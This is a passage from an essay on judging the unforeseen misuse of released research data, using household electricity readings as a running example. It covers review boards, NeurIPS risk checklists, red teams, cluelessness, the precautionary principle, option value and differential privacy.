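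The board's original request also had little legal support. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this ruled out redaction unless officials used export controls. Classification was impractical too, because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories.

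The reversal alone doesn't show that the review failed, because a board should change its advice when it learns something new. The divided vote is more worrying. Everyone involved could name the harm and the experts had read the papers, yet a third of those voting on one paper still disagreed with the rest. The board would not have been asked about a harm that nobody had named.

The review also came very late. The teams had finished their experiments and written them up, so the only question left was how much to publish. Vennis and colleagues complain that authorities often assess research at this stage, so they recommend repeating the Quickscan throughout a project. Checking a data file at upload is also late, because by then the researcher has usually promised it to a funder, a journal and several colleagues.

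### Declaring that there is no risk

Smith and Sandbrink suggest that repositories should require everyone who deposits data, code or laboratory methods to declare that the material has no dual-use potential, according to a list of criteria. Repositories would refuse material that fails the criteria unless the depositor has reduced the risk. Machine learning researchers already make a similar declaration when they submit to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. They must state on a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse.

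Authors can answer yes, no or "NA", which under the conference's guidelines means the paper poses no such risks. In 2025 a typical author chose NA and copied that explanation, writing "The paper poses no such risks." This is often obviously true, for instance when the paper proves a theorem and releases nothing.

An author who had not thought about misuse at all could write the same sentence, and so could one who had found a misuse and decided it was too unlikely to count as "high risk". Like a note that somebody looked for misuses and found none, the answer gives a conclusion without describing the search. It has some value because a named person has made a public claim that others can challenge, and a few authors may stop to think before making it.

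NeurIPS used to require more. In 2020 every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, but the next year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such requirements need clearer guidance, better incentives for authors and more open discussion. *Thorny Roses* (2023), by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, surveyed people who work on language technology. Most respondents worried that others might misuse their research, but they took only limited action. If that is still true, researchers give the usual answer on the checklist more because they make little effort than because they aren't worried.

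A form could ask for the missing facts: who looked for risks, for how long, what kinds of harm they considered, and which ones they found and dismissed. Authors could still give lazy answers, but a reader would learn far more from "one person, ten minutes, privacy only" than from "no such risks".

### Should everyone check everything?

In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans objects to the way governments have used lists of known threats. He says that oversight spends most of its resources on research that officials already know might be dangerous and leaves hardly any for the rest. He sees little sense in having special rules only for known threats, because new ones are likely to come from somewhere else. He calls the use of lists "pointillist" but "still essential". *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, a later paper, describes a growing consensus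 that new techniques have undermined the assumptions behind lists of agents.

One objection to checking every paper is that it would take too much time. Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 papers, which covered two years of papers on one server for one branch of science. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 26,000 hours, or roughly fifteen people working for a year.

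The reviewers would also raise many false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one paper in a thousand has a serious misuse, and that reviewers catch all of these but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless papers. They would catch 53 dangerous papers and flag about 1,050 harmless ones. Someone would then have to examine every flagged paper while its authors waited. Such delays seem to be a real problem, since scientists on the paused tuberculosis projects lost time on research that was probably not very dangerous.

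The reply is a good objection to a full review of every paper, but Evans mostly asks for other measures. He wants scientists to learn to think about security, starting as students, and funders to include social scientists and people from outside universities on review panels. He also praises the US defence research agency DARPA for setting up advisory groups on ethics and dual use while still planning a programme. These measures take much less work than reading every paper, and they might reach research that no list covers.

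Random sampling would be another compromise. Suppose an outside team audited 200 randomly chosen datasets whose makers had declared no risk, and found that four could be seriously misused. That would suggest that about 2 per cent of such declarations are wrong, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be 1 per cent or 5. The audits in the new US policy could produce an estimate like this for biology. But if the auditors look only for the seven listed outcomes, they will find researchers who misapplied the list and miss dangers that the list leaves out. An auditor with a different background, and permission to report anything worrying, would be more useful.

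### Ways to search harder

Researchers who want to do more than fill in a form can choose from several methods, but the evidence that these methods work is weaker than their popularity suggests.

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for people about to start a project. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down the reasons separately before discussing them. The electricity researcher could ask her colleagues to imagine that, three years from now, somebody has used the readings to do serious harm, and give them ten minutes to write down what happened. Because she has asked everyone to assume that the release led to harm, they can doubt that the file is safe without seeming disloyal.

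Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He was citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely occurred. But the experiment counted explanations of imaginary events, so it could not establish that the additional reasons were correct. A later study by Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That is useful for an overconfident researcher, but a researcher can become less confident and still miss the misuse that matters.

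A red team is a group that acts as an attacker. Known misuses give some reason to think that outsiders see things insiders don't. A student spotted the military bases on the fitness map, and a conference invitation prompted the drug-discovery scientists to look for misuse. However, those searches became famous because they succeeded. Showing that red teams find more than insiders would require giving both groups the same files and the same amount of time, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for scientific data.

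The outsiders should differ from one another as well as from the researcher. For household readings, a burglary detective, an insurance analyst and someone who helps people escape violent partners would each have a different idea of what an attacker wants. The researcher should avoid telling them which harms she has already considered until they have written their own lists.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a narrower exercise called the motivated intruder test. A tester with no prior knowledge tries to identify someone in a supposedly anonymous file. The tester is reasonably competent and determined, and may use the internet, libraries and public records or question people who might know something, but is not a hacker and doesn't commit crimes. If such a person would probably succeed, the file is not anonymous enough.

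This test has an advantage over a brainstorm because it gives a definite result. The researcher could give a tester fifty of her electricity records and count how many households he identifies correctly, checking his answers against the true addresses, which she holds.

The test's results go out of date quickly, though. With the kind of AI search that Li ran on the Anthropic interviews, the determined amateur in the regulator's test can now do work that once needed a specialist, so a file that passed in 2015 might fail today. The researcher would have to repeat the test for as long as the file is in circulation.

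The test also checks only whether people can be identified. The wartime tables of Japanese Americans would have passed because they contained no individual records, but the army used them anyway. A file of hourly readings could pass and still reveal which districts are empty in August. Because the test assumes an intruder with no special knowledge, it leaves out an insurer who employs doctors and statisticians, too.

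Language models can help with the wider search because they quickly produce long lists of possible harms. Zijie Wang and colleagues built a tool called Farsight (2024), which shows people designing AI applications a set of possible harms, some of them written by a language model. They tested it with 42 people, who were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. The result is encouraging, but the study was about AI applications rather than scientific data, and it did not establish that the participants found the harms that would really occur.

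A model might suggest the burglary risk at once, which would improve on the afternoon's search. But if every researcher asks the same few models, they will get similar suggestions and miss the same misuses, so a thousand searches might find little more than a few independent ones would. Models may also refuse to discuss the most serious misuses, since their developers train them to avoid giving dangerous advice. A researcher who got no alarming answer would not know whether the model had found no serious misuse or had withheld one.

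Reviewers may disagree about the results of any of these methods. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) collected detailed reviews of synthetic biology projects for *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, and noted that there had been little research on whether reviewers of the same project agree about its risks.

### When the search creates the danger

A thorough check for misuse can produce something more dangerous than the material being checked. When the drug-discovery scientists looked for lethal molecules, they created a list that somebody could steal, in addition to the model that somebody could already misuse. They needed the demonstration to convince themselves, and perhaps their colleagues, that the danger was real.

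The Dutch office avoided part of this problem by not storing answers to the Quickscan. The 2026 US policy allows review committees to use non-disclosure agreements and lists an information hazard among the serious consequences that reviewers should consider. Such measures would be excessive for the electricity file, since burglars can work out for themselves that empty houses use little power. But for a file about a dangerous microbe, a written list of misuses might need more protection than the data.

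To decide whether to ask for help, a researcher needs to know roughly who could be hurt, how badly and by what kind of person. She can often learn this, and stop, before working out how an attacker would do it. She should also decide before a red team starts who will receive its findings and where they will be kept, because afterwards several people will already know them.

Outsiders can't learn from searches for misuse that are kept secret. Rappert complained that nobody had systematic figures on how often reviewers flagged research or what they decided, so nobody could tell whether the reviews worked. Journals and funders could publish those figures, including how often a second reviewer disagreed with the first, without naming any papers.

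## How should harms that nobody has named be weighed against benefits?

However hard a researcher searches, some misuses may escape her, and eventually she has to decide whether to upload the file. Douglas's sum for the virus project would have had no line for a harm that the scientist hadn't thought of. One remedy is to add a line for residual harm, meaning the expected harm from misuses that nobody has listed, and, in fairness, another for benefits that nobody has listed. The expected value of a release is then

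named benefits + unforeseen benefits − named harms − residual harm

where each term is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

Suppose the electricity researcher expects 100 units of benefit, on an arbitrary scale, from better planning of the grid and 30 from uses that nobody has thought of yet. On the same scale, she expects 10 units of harm from burglary and the other misuses people have pointed out, and 50 from misuses that nobody has named. Releasing the file to everyone would then be worth 130 − 60, or 70 units, and withholding it would be worth nothing. If she gave the file only to approved users, she might keep 80 per cent of the benefit and let through 30 per cent of the harm. That comes to 104 − 18, or 86 units, so controlled access would be her best choice.

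These numbers are invented, and the result is not evidence about any real file, but the example can still show which numbers matter. If she had counted only the benefits and harms she could name, full release would have come to 90 units and controlled access to 77, and she would have released the file to everyone.

Controlled access gives up 26 units of benefit to prevent 42 units of harm. Full release would be better only if the residual harm were below about 27 units, rather than the estimated 50, and withholding the file would be best only if it were above about 337. The researcher therefore doesn't need a precise figure for residual harm, but she does need to know whether it is closer to 20 or 50. She also needs to know how much research the access rules would discourage. If controlled access kept only 60 per cent of the benefit, its net benefit would fall to 60 units and full release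 would be better.

### Putting a number on harms nobody has listed

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where reliable evidence supplies the probabilities, from uncertainty, where it doesn't. Unforeseen misuse looks like plain uncertainty, so many people would object that any figure a researcher gives for harms she can't describe is made up. But the philosopher Steve Clarke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), points out that most real decisions mix risk and uncertainty. An insurer can't anticipate everything that might damage a house, but still has to price the policy, and does so partly by stipulation.

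The electricity researcher has nothing comparable to the thousands of past claims the insurer can work from. But if she leaves unnamed harms out of the comparison, she is in effect counting them as zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

She can make the guess less arbitrary by multiplying the chance that her file has an undiscovered serious misuse by the average harm such files do. After a casual search that found nothing, the chance was about 8.2 per cent. If such files eventually do 600 units of harm on average, including the many that nobody ever exploits, her residual harm would be about 49 units. After a thorough search that found nothing, the chance would be about 1.1 per cent and the residual harm less than 7 units. Full release would then come to about 113 units and controlled access to 99, so a better search could change her decision even if it found no misuse.

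She should also use the average harm, not the most likely harm. Suppose the residual harm has a 90 per cent chance of being 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of being 410. The average is 50, but the most likely figure is 10, and using 10 would lead her to choose full release. Harm can't fall below zero but can be enormous, so the average will often be well above the typical case.

This is probably the best way to understand the advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) that uncertainty about how hazardous some information is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a hazard tends to be worse than overestimating it. If the researcher's uncertainty were evenly spread around 50, it would not change the sum.

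### What would have happened anyway

Some of the harm might happen even if the researcher kept the file to herself. Only the counterfactual effect of a release, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, should be counted. If a burglar would have found an empty house anyway from its overflowing letterbox, the burglary doesn't count as harm done by the file.

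Suppose four fifths of the harm would happen anyway. The release then causes only 12 of the 60 units of harm, and full release is worth 130 − 12 = 118 units. Controlled access is worth about 100, because it still loses 26 units of benefit and now prevents only about 8 units of harm. The table shows how the ranking changes.

| What the researcher counts | Full release | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|
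| Named benefits and harms only | 90 | 77 |
| Unforeseen benefits and residual harm as well | 70 | 86 |
| The same, if four fifths of all the harm would happen anyway | 118 | 100 |
| The same, if four fifths of the named harm only would happen anyway | 78 | 88 |
| The same, if four fifths of all the harm and all the benefit would happen anyway | 14 | 17 |

The last two rows show the risk of applying this discount too freely. The researcher may have good evidence that burglars don't need her file, but she can't say that a misuse would have happened anyway when she doesn't know what the misuse is. The discount could reasonably cover the residual harm if very similar files were already public, since people could use those instead. But researchers could use them too, so much of the benefit would also have happened without her.

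Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists working in biology try to predict hazards before they begin the work, and consider how much the new information would help good and bad actors, given what is already widely available. When scientists disclose the information, Lewis and colleagues recommend choosing the method that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones.

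If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, publishing one of them is usually less dangerous when many of the others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is usually the most dangerous to publish. The risk also depends on who the bad actors are. A few highly skilled ones probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so sharing it adds little risk. If there are many unskilled ones, which is closer to the case with burglars, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

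Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use some knowledge but not to discover it. For household electricity readings that group is very large, because anybody can open a spreadsheet but hardly anybody can collect hourly readings from four thousand homes. An attacker might work out a mathematical method independently, but could not work out when a particular family was on holiday without data. The chance that attackers would have got the information anyway is therefore often a weaker reason to discount the harm from releasing data than from publishing ideas.

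Researchers sometimes argue that they may as well publish because another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should have no place in the decision. Suppose ten groups hold similar files and each expects the other nine to publish. Each would reason that its own release adds almost nothing, so all ten would publish. Each might be right about its own contribution, but together they would have caused preventable harm. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice seems right for files that other groups might publish, but it has less force for files that are already public, since no change of policy can undo their release.

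### When release helps the defenders

Publication can also prevent harm by helping people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe say this depends on whether defenders already knew about the danger, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it would be to spread. Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Announcing a flaw therefore usually does more good than harm once the company has had time to prepare.

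Their example of the opposite is a 2003 paper on locks, in which a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said that the only simple way to fully solve the problem was to give up master keys. Owners would have had to change their locks building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe, writing mainly about AI research, thought its misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to change than software. They tentatively concluded that publishing would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so it would affect only the harm in the electricity researcher's calculation.

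Data about people is harder to fix after release than software is. Releasing household electricity readings would let well-meaning people look for misuses, and they might find one before a criminal did, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with the Netflix ratings. But Netflix couldn't repair the copies that people had already downloaded, and the families can't change how much power they used last winter. The warning would mostly protect people in later datasets.

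Secrecy can increase harm too. Lewis and colleagues point out that when researchers withheld the genetic sequence of the new toxin in 2013, they also limited how many groups could study it. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked against it after all.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who set out the risks of both sharing and secrecy, give an older example. In 1972 a graduate student told other students about her laboratory's plan to move genetic material between species. A scientist outside the laboratory then raised a possible danger with her supervisor that the laboratory had not fully thought through. The scientist could raise it in time because the student had talked about the work.

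### Do the unforeseen effects cancel out?

Some people would rather delete the lines for unnamed harms and unnamed benefits. Nobody knows what these effects are, so perhaps they cancel out and the researcher should decide based on the effects she can name. In the worked example, that would mean full release, at 90 units against 77.

Philosophers have debated this kind of cancelling more generally. James Lenman claimed in 2000 that consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences, can't guide anyone because we know almost none of the consequences of what we do. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly alters other people's journeys. One of them conceives a child a few seconds later than they otherwise would have, so a different child is born, and the effects of that child's life continue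 for centuries. Those effects will almost certainly outweigh the good done to the old lady.

Greaves denies that the actual effects cancel. If you toss a coin repeatedly and step left for tails and right for heads, the steps partly offset each other, but your typical distance from the starting point keeps growing, from about 8 steps after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. Likewise, the sum of many unforeseeable effects is unlikely to be near zero.

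Before the first toss, though, left and right are equally likely, so the expected position is the starting point. Likewise, for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects alone.

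Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, by which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we might give it an even chance of being red, because it is either red or not red. But if we list ten possible colours, the same reasoning gives red a one-in-ten chance. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but thinks some restricted version must be right, since we rely on something like it for coin tosses and in interpreting medical trials. The two stories about the dictator match so exactly that giving them different probabilities would be absurd.

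Greaves then describes cases where no such match exists. Charities that distribute bed nets against malaria save children's lives, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this effect is good in the long run and that it is bad, but they are of different kinds, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because inconclusive arguments on both sides don't make two possibilities equally likely.

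Releasing a dataset is much more like the bed nets than the old lady. Its accidental effects on who meets whom can safely be ignored, but the electricity researcher's unnamed harms and benefits are different. Releasing her file makes it easier for strangers to misuse it and to discover something with it, and neither is equally likely to happen by some other route if she withholds it. She has a reason to expect unforeseen harm from release and a separate reason to expect unforeseen benefit, and nothing guarantees that the harm and the benefit are the same size.

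Unforeseen harms and benefits don't necessarily cancel out when they are equally likely, because they may differ in size. Suppose an unforeseen use is as likely to be harmful as helpful, but the average harmful use does 100 units of harm and the average helpful one brings 60 units of benefit. If a researcher expects one such use, she should count 50 units of expected harm and 30 of expected benefit.

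The unforeseen harms and benefits of releasing data are probably not symmetrical. A researcher who withholds a file can usually release it later if somebody thinks of a valuable use, but she can't recall a released file if somebody thinks of a harmful one. The worst harms may also be far larger than the typical benefit. Lewis and colleagues thought the case for disclosure was stronger for the toxin, where the worst outcome was a limited attack, than for the mousepox work, where it was a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

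Taking unnamed harms into account doesn't always favour caution, because some unforeseen benefits have also been very large, as with the number theory that Hardy thought useless. A field's record may be a better guide than any general argument. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) replied to Lenman that we can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to turn out well, even if we can't trace the consequences of a single act. Openly sharing measurements of stars or soil looks like such a pattern, but openly sharing lists of where members of a minority live has a much worse record.

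Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Even if Yim is right, comparing the consequences of releasing and withholding may not be hopeless. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that saving a life matters just as much in absolute terms when much larger unknown effects surround it. In the same way, the researcher's 100 units of better grid planning are worth just as much when there are other effects she can't see.

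Greaves also explores what someone should do if she can narrow a probability only to a range. Suppose the electricity researcher can say only that the residual harm is between 10 and 200 units. At 10, full release is worth 110 units and controlled access 98. At 200, full release is worth −80 and controlled access 41. A permissive rule allows any option unless a single alternative beats it across the whole range. That would rule out withholding, which controlled access always beats, but allow either full release or controlled access. She might then reasonably prefer controlled access, which is 12 units worse than full release at the low end of the range and 121 units better at the high end.

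A stricter rule allows an option only if no alternative beats it anywhere in the range. Full release loses at 200, controlled access loses at 10 and withholding loses everywhere, so the rule forbids all three.

### The precautionary principle

Advocates of the precautionary principle face the same difficulty. The principle began in Swedish and West German environmental policy. Clarke says it has at least 20 versions, which have little in common except that they all favour precaution in some way. He classifies them by how they relate to cost–benefit analysis, which adds up expected gains and losses.

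The 1992 Rio Declaration says that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This corrects a common misuse of cost–benefit analysis, in which officials counted only the harms that scientists had firmly established. Applied to data, the same principle would mean that a researcher shouldn't leave out the residual harm merely because she can't prove it, and the extra line in her sum already includes it.

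The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to go ahead. This is a reasonable demand if she has to explain how she searched for possible misuses, who helped her and what they found, but she can't prove that no misuse exists, because no search can rule out what nobody can yet think of.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle ignore benefits. A European conference on the protection of the seas declared in 1994 that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. There is always a small amount of doubt about releasing household electricity readings, so the strong principle forbids it. But it also forbids withholding them, because the researcher can't rule out that engineers without the readings would fail to notice an overloaded part of the grid, and that a winter power cut would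 kill people.

Critics, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Clarke gives the example of a country that is short of energy. Nuclear power stations carry risks, fossil fuels worsen climate change and asking people to use less energy might cause unrest, so the principle rules out all three.

People who use the strong principle seldom notice this, because they apply it to one option at a time and to the most vivid danger. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying. An estimated 350 extra people died on the roads in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 who died aboard the four aircraft.

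Defenders of the strong principle have tried to keep it from forbidding everything by applying it only to risks above some threshold of likelihood or seriousness. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy". If the threshold is too high, the principle misses many of the dangers its supporters care about, and if it is too low, the principle still forbids everything. We usually don't know where to set the threshold, because the principle is meant for cases where we know little about the risks. Harms that nobody has named make this worse, because nobody can say whether they are above it.

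Stephen Gardiner proposed another solution in 2006. He would guard against the worst case only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could not accept the worst outcome. These conditions may well hold for precise instructions that are useful for little besides a weapon. They don't hold for the electricity file, because the reason to release it is the gain to the grid. Clarke doubts that Gardiner's version or any other has solved the problem.

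Frida Kuhlau and three colleagues wrote a version of the precautionary principle for dual-use research in 2011. Under it, when there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate material, technology or knowledge in the life sciences threatens health or security, scientists must take precautions that meet the concern. Clarke finds this too vague to apply. It might just mean that serious risks need serious remedies, which cost–benefit analysis already implies. It might be a reminder not to overlook security, in which case he wants evidence that scientists do overlook it. Or it might require scientists to remove every concern before going ahead, which would forbid too much.

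The evidence is mixed on whether biologists overlook possible misuse of their work. Clarke mentions the ethicist Michael Selgelid's suggestion that biologists have a history of ignoring the dual-use potential of genetics. But a survey of US life scientists, which David Resnik describes in the same book, found that most were aware of biosecurity issues. The larger problem is that a harm nobody has named doesn't give rise to a credible concern. On a natural reading, the Kuhlau principle therefore doesn't cover such harms, while the strong principle treats them as a reason to forbid everything.

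Clarke's more practical point is that the word "dilemma" encourages people to compare going ahead with stopping and to overlook other options. If the electricity researcher had compared only full release and withholding, she would have chosen release, worth 70 units against zero, and missed the option worth 86. She could also decide later.

### What waiting is worth

A researcher who withholds a file today can still release it next year, but she can't undo a release. Economists have worked out how to value this difference, starting with separate 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value.

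The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, explains the concept with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The income from farming is known, but the value of the forest is uncertain. If the government waits to learn more, clearing the forest is worth 140 in either case, while keeping it is worth 320 if it proves very valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. A government that waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but one that clears it at once loses the chance of 320.

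The electricity researcher can do the same calculation. Suppose again that there is a 90 per cent chance that the residual harm is 10 units and a 10 per cent chance that it is 410, and that she could find out which by waiting a year. If it is 10, she will release the file to everyone and gain 110 units. If it is 410, even controlled access would do more harm than good, so she will withhold the file and gain nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 110, or 99 units, compared with 86 for controlled access today. The information is worth the difference, 13 units, and she should wait only if the loss to the grid from the delay would be smaller than that.

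In practice she would not learn the answer for certain. Suppose outside reviewers would spot the danger only half the time and never raise a false alarm. Waiting for them would be worth about 87 units, only one more than acting now. The gain is small because controlled access already prevents most of the harm and a review that finds nothing still leaves her unsure. If the reviewers took a year, the loss from the delay would almost certainly exceed the gain from the review.

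The OECD chapter reports a similar result for real forests. A 2002 study of Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, the researcher might do better to find out how much the grid engineers need hourly readings than to calculate the value of delay.

The OECD chapter says there is nothing to be gained by delay if the ignorance can't be resolved. Leaving the file on her computer for a year won't teach the researcher anything about its misuses. To learn more, she would have to ask a burglary detective, pay someone to try to identify the households, or see what happens to similar files that other people have released. The last option won't work if every researcher waits for someone else to release first.

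Delaying release, even if the time is used well, does little to prevent a harm that depends on a method nobody will invent for ten years. Crawford and colleagues give the example of a dangerous virus's genome, which scientists put online before anyone could build an organism from its sequence. Waiting a year would not have reduced that danger, and waiting until nobody could ever misuse the sequence would have meant never publishing it.

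Delay can also do lasting damage. If engineers have to decide next spring where to strengthen the grid, readings that arrive in the summer will be too late, and a power line in the wrong place may stay there for decades. Patients may die while researchers hold back medical data. So a researcher who decides to wait should write down what she hopes to find out, who will find it out, and the date on which she will decide regardless.

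## Can a release be made safer without foreseeing every misuse?

Delay helps the electricity researcher only if somebody uses the time to look for misuses. She could instead limit the damage from any misuse, including an unforeseen one, by altering the data or restricting who can use it. Differential privacy, a way of altering data, has a mathematical guarantee that holds even against attacks nobody has invented, but the guarantee covers only some harms. Controlled access can reduce more kinds of harm, but it relies on people keeping their promises, and some have broken them.

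### A guarantee against unknown attacks

A researcher who removes names from a file has to guess what else an attacker might know. The Massachusetts insurance commission overlooked the voter roll that Latanya Sweeney used. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a condition, now known as differential privacy, that makes no assumption about what an attacker already knows. It applies to the procedure that turns private data into something publishable.

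The procedure has to involve chance. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr stands for probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the researcher chooses. When ε is small, she would have been almost as likely to publish the same output if that one record had been different, so readers can learn very little about that person from it. When ε is zero, the output can't depend on anybody's data, so it is useless.

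Survey researchers used a procedure of this kind long before the definition existed. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for questions that people might not want to answer honestly. Suppose a researcher asks each household whether its home stood empty for the first week of August. Someone in the household tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. On average, half the households answer truthfully because of the first toss, and half of the rest give the true answer by chance, so each answer has a three in four chance of being true.

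A household that was away says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one that stayed at home says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose a burglar thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular family goes away in August, which is odds of 1 to 99. Seeing a "yes" from the family raises his odds to 3 to 99, or a probability of about 2.9 per cent. Seeing a "no" lowers the probability to about 0.3 per cent.

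He may also have read the family's holiday posts or talked to a neighbour. That would change the probability he starts from, but the family's answer still couldn't multiply his odds by more than three.

The engineers can still estimate the share of households that are away. If 30 per cent were really away, about 40 per cent of all households would say "yes", 25 per cent because of the second coin and 15 per cent because they answered truthfully. Subtracting 25 from 40 and doubling the result gives 30. With 4,000 households, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if everyone had answered honestly.

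She could be much more accurate if the families trusted her with their true answers. She would count the empty homes herself and add a small random number to the total before publishing it. For the same ε, the random number would typically change the total by about one household. But she would then hold the true answers, which somebody could steal or a court could demand.

The protection holds however anyone later analyses the published result, even with methods nobody has invented yet. Any later analysis works from that result, and no possible result is more than three times as likely with the family's true record as with a different one, so the same limit applies to every conclusion drawn from it.

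The limit also applies to what people do with the result. Suppose an insurer who read the release would have a 2 per cent chance of raising a family's premium if the family had not taken part. Taking part could raise that chance to at most 6 per cent if ε is ln 3, or at most about 2.2 per cent if ε is 0.1. The researcher can therefore limit part of the residual risk without knowing what the insurer was looking for or listing the possible harms.

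How low the ceiling is depends on ε. The table shows what happens to an attacker who starts from 1 per cent.

| ε | How often a randomised answer is true | Highest probability after seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 75% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

An organisation can truthfully say that it uses differential privacy while promising almost no protection. The US Census Bureau used a slightly weaker form of the definition for its 2020 census, with a total ε of about 17 for the tables about people that states use to redraw voting districts. In the worst case, this would let an attacker multiply the odds on a guess about someone by about 28 million. The real protection is probably much stronger, because the bureau divided that total among many separate figures and an attacker would have to combine them all perfectly. But this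 argument depends on what attackers can do in practice, and the definition was meant to make such arguments unnecessary.

The ε values also add up when she publishes more about the same people. If each family answered the August question ten times with fresh coins, the burglar's odds could grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049.

### What the guarantee leaves open

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested a stronger aim, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful release can achieve this against every possible attacker.

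A burglar might hear from a neighbour that the family at number 12 always goes away in the week when the district uses the least electricity. He can't tell which week that is until a researcher publishes the district's weekly averages, which would reveal it even if the family contributed no readings.

Dwork's proof shows that no method can guarantee both useful data and no harm to anybody. A release is useful only if people learn something from it that they could not have predicted. Suppose an attacker holds an encrypted secret about somebody, and the key is exactly what people learn from the release. He can read the secret only once the data is released. The full proof also covers noisy releases, from which people learn the key only approximately. The attacker is contrived, but he is enough to rule out such a guarantee. Differential privacy guarantees only that a person is almost as safe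 in the dataset as out of it.

Adding random noise to data does not protect people from findings about groups they belong to. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more whether or not he took part, and that finding was the purpose of the study. Noisy totals of electricity use could still show that one district empties every August. The wartime tables that guided the removal of Japanese Americans would have been almost as useful if a random person or two had been added to the count for each city block.

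The guarantee is also weaker for people whose records are alike. If five related families always go away together, a burglar who knows this can combine their five answers and multiply his odds by up to 3^5, or 243. If he had put the chance that they were away at 1 per cent, it could rise to 71 per cent.

Some research needs exact records. An engineer who studies how one home's demand jumps when its heat pump starts can't work with readings that are mostly noise. Suppose the researcher caps every reading at 5 kilowatts and wants ε to be ln 3 for a household's whole year. With the simplest method, she could publish a typical day, made up of 24 hourly averages over the year, with an error of about 27 watts per home. If she published a separate average for each of the year's 8,760 hours, the error would be about 10 kilowatts per home, twice the cap. Better methods would need less noise, but no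 method could publish each home's exact readings and keep the guarantee.

Differential privacy is even less useful for the genetic sequence of a virus. The sequence contains no personal information to protect, and adding random errors may make it useless to a vaccine designer. A researcher who has to share such data exactly can only reduce the risk by choosing who receives it.

### Tiers of access

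Archives usually let anyone download harmless files, ask users to register for others, and give the most sensitive only to researchers whose plans they have approved. Many British archives follow the Five Safes, a checklist that covers the project, the people, the data, the place where researchers work and the results they take away.

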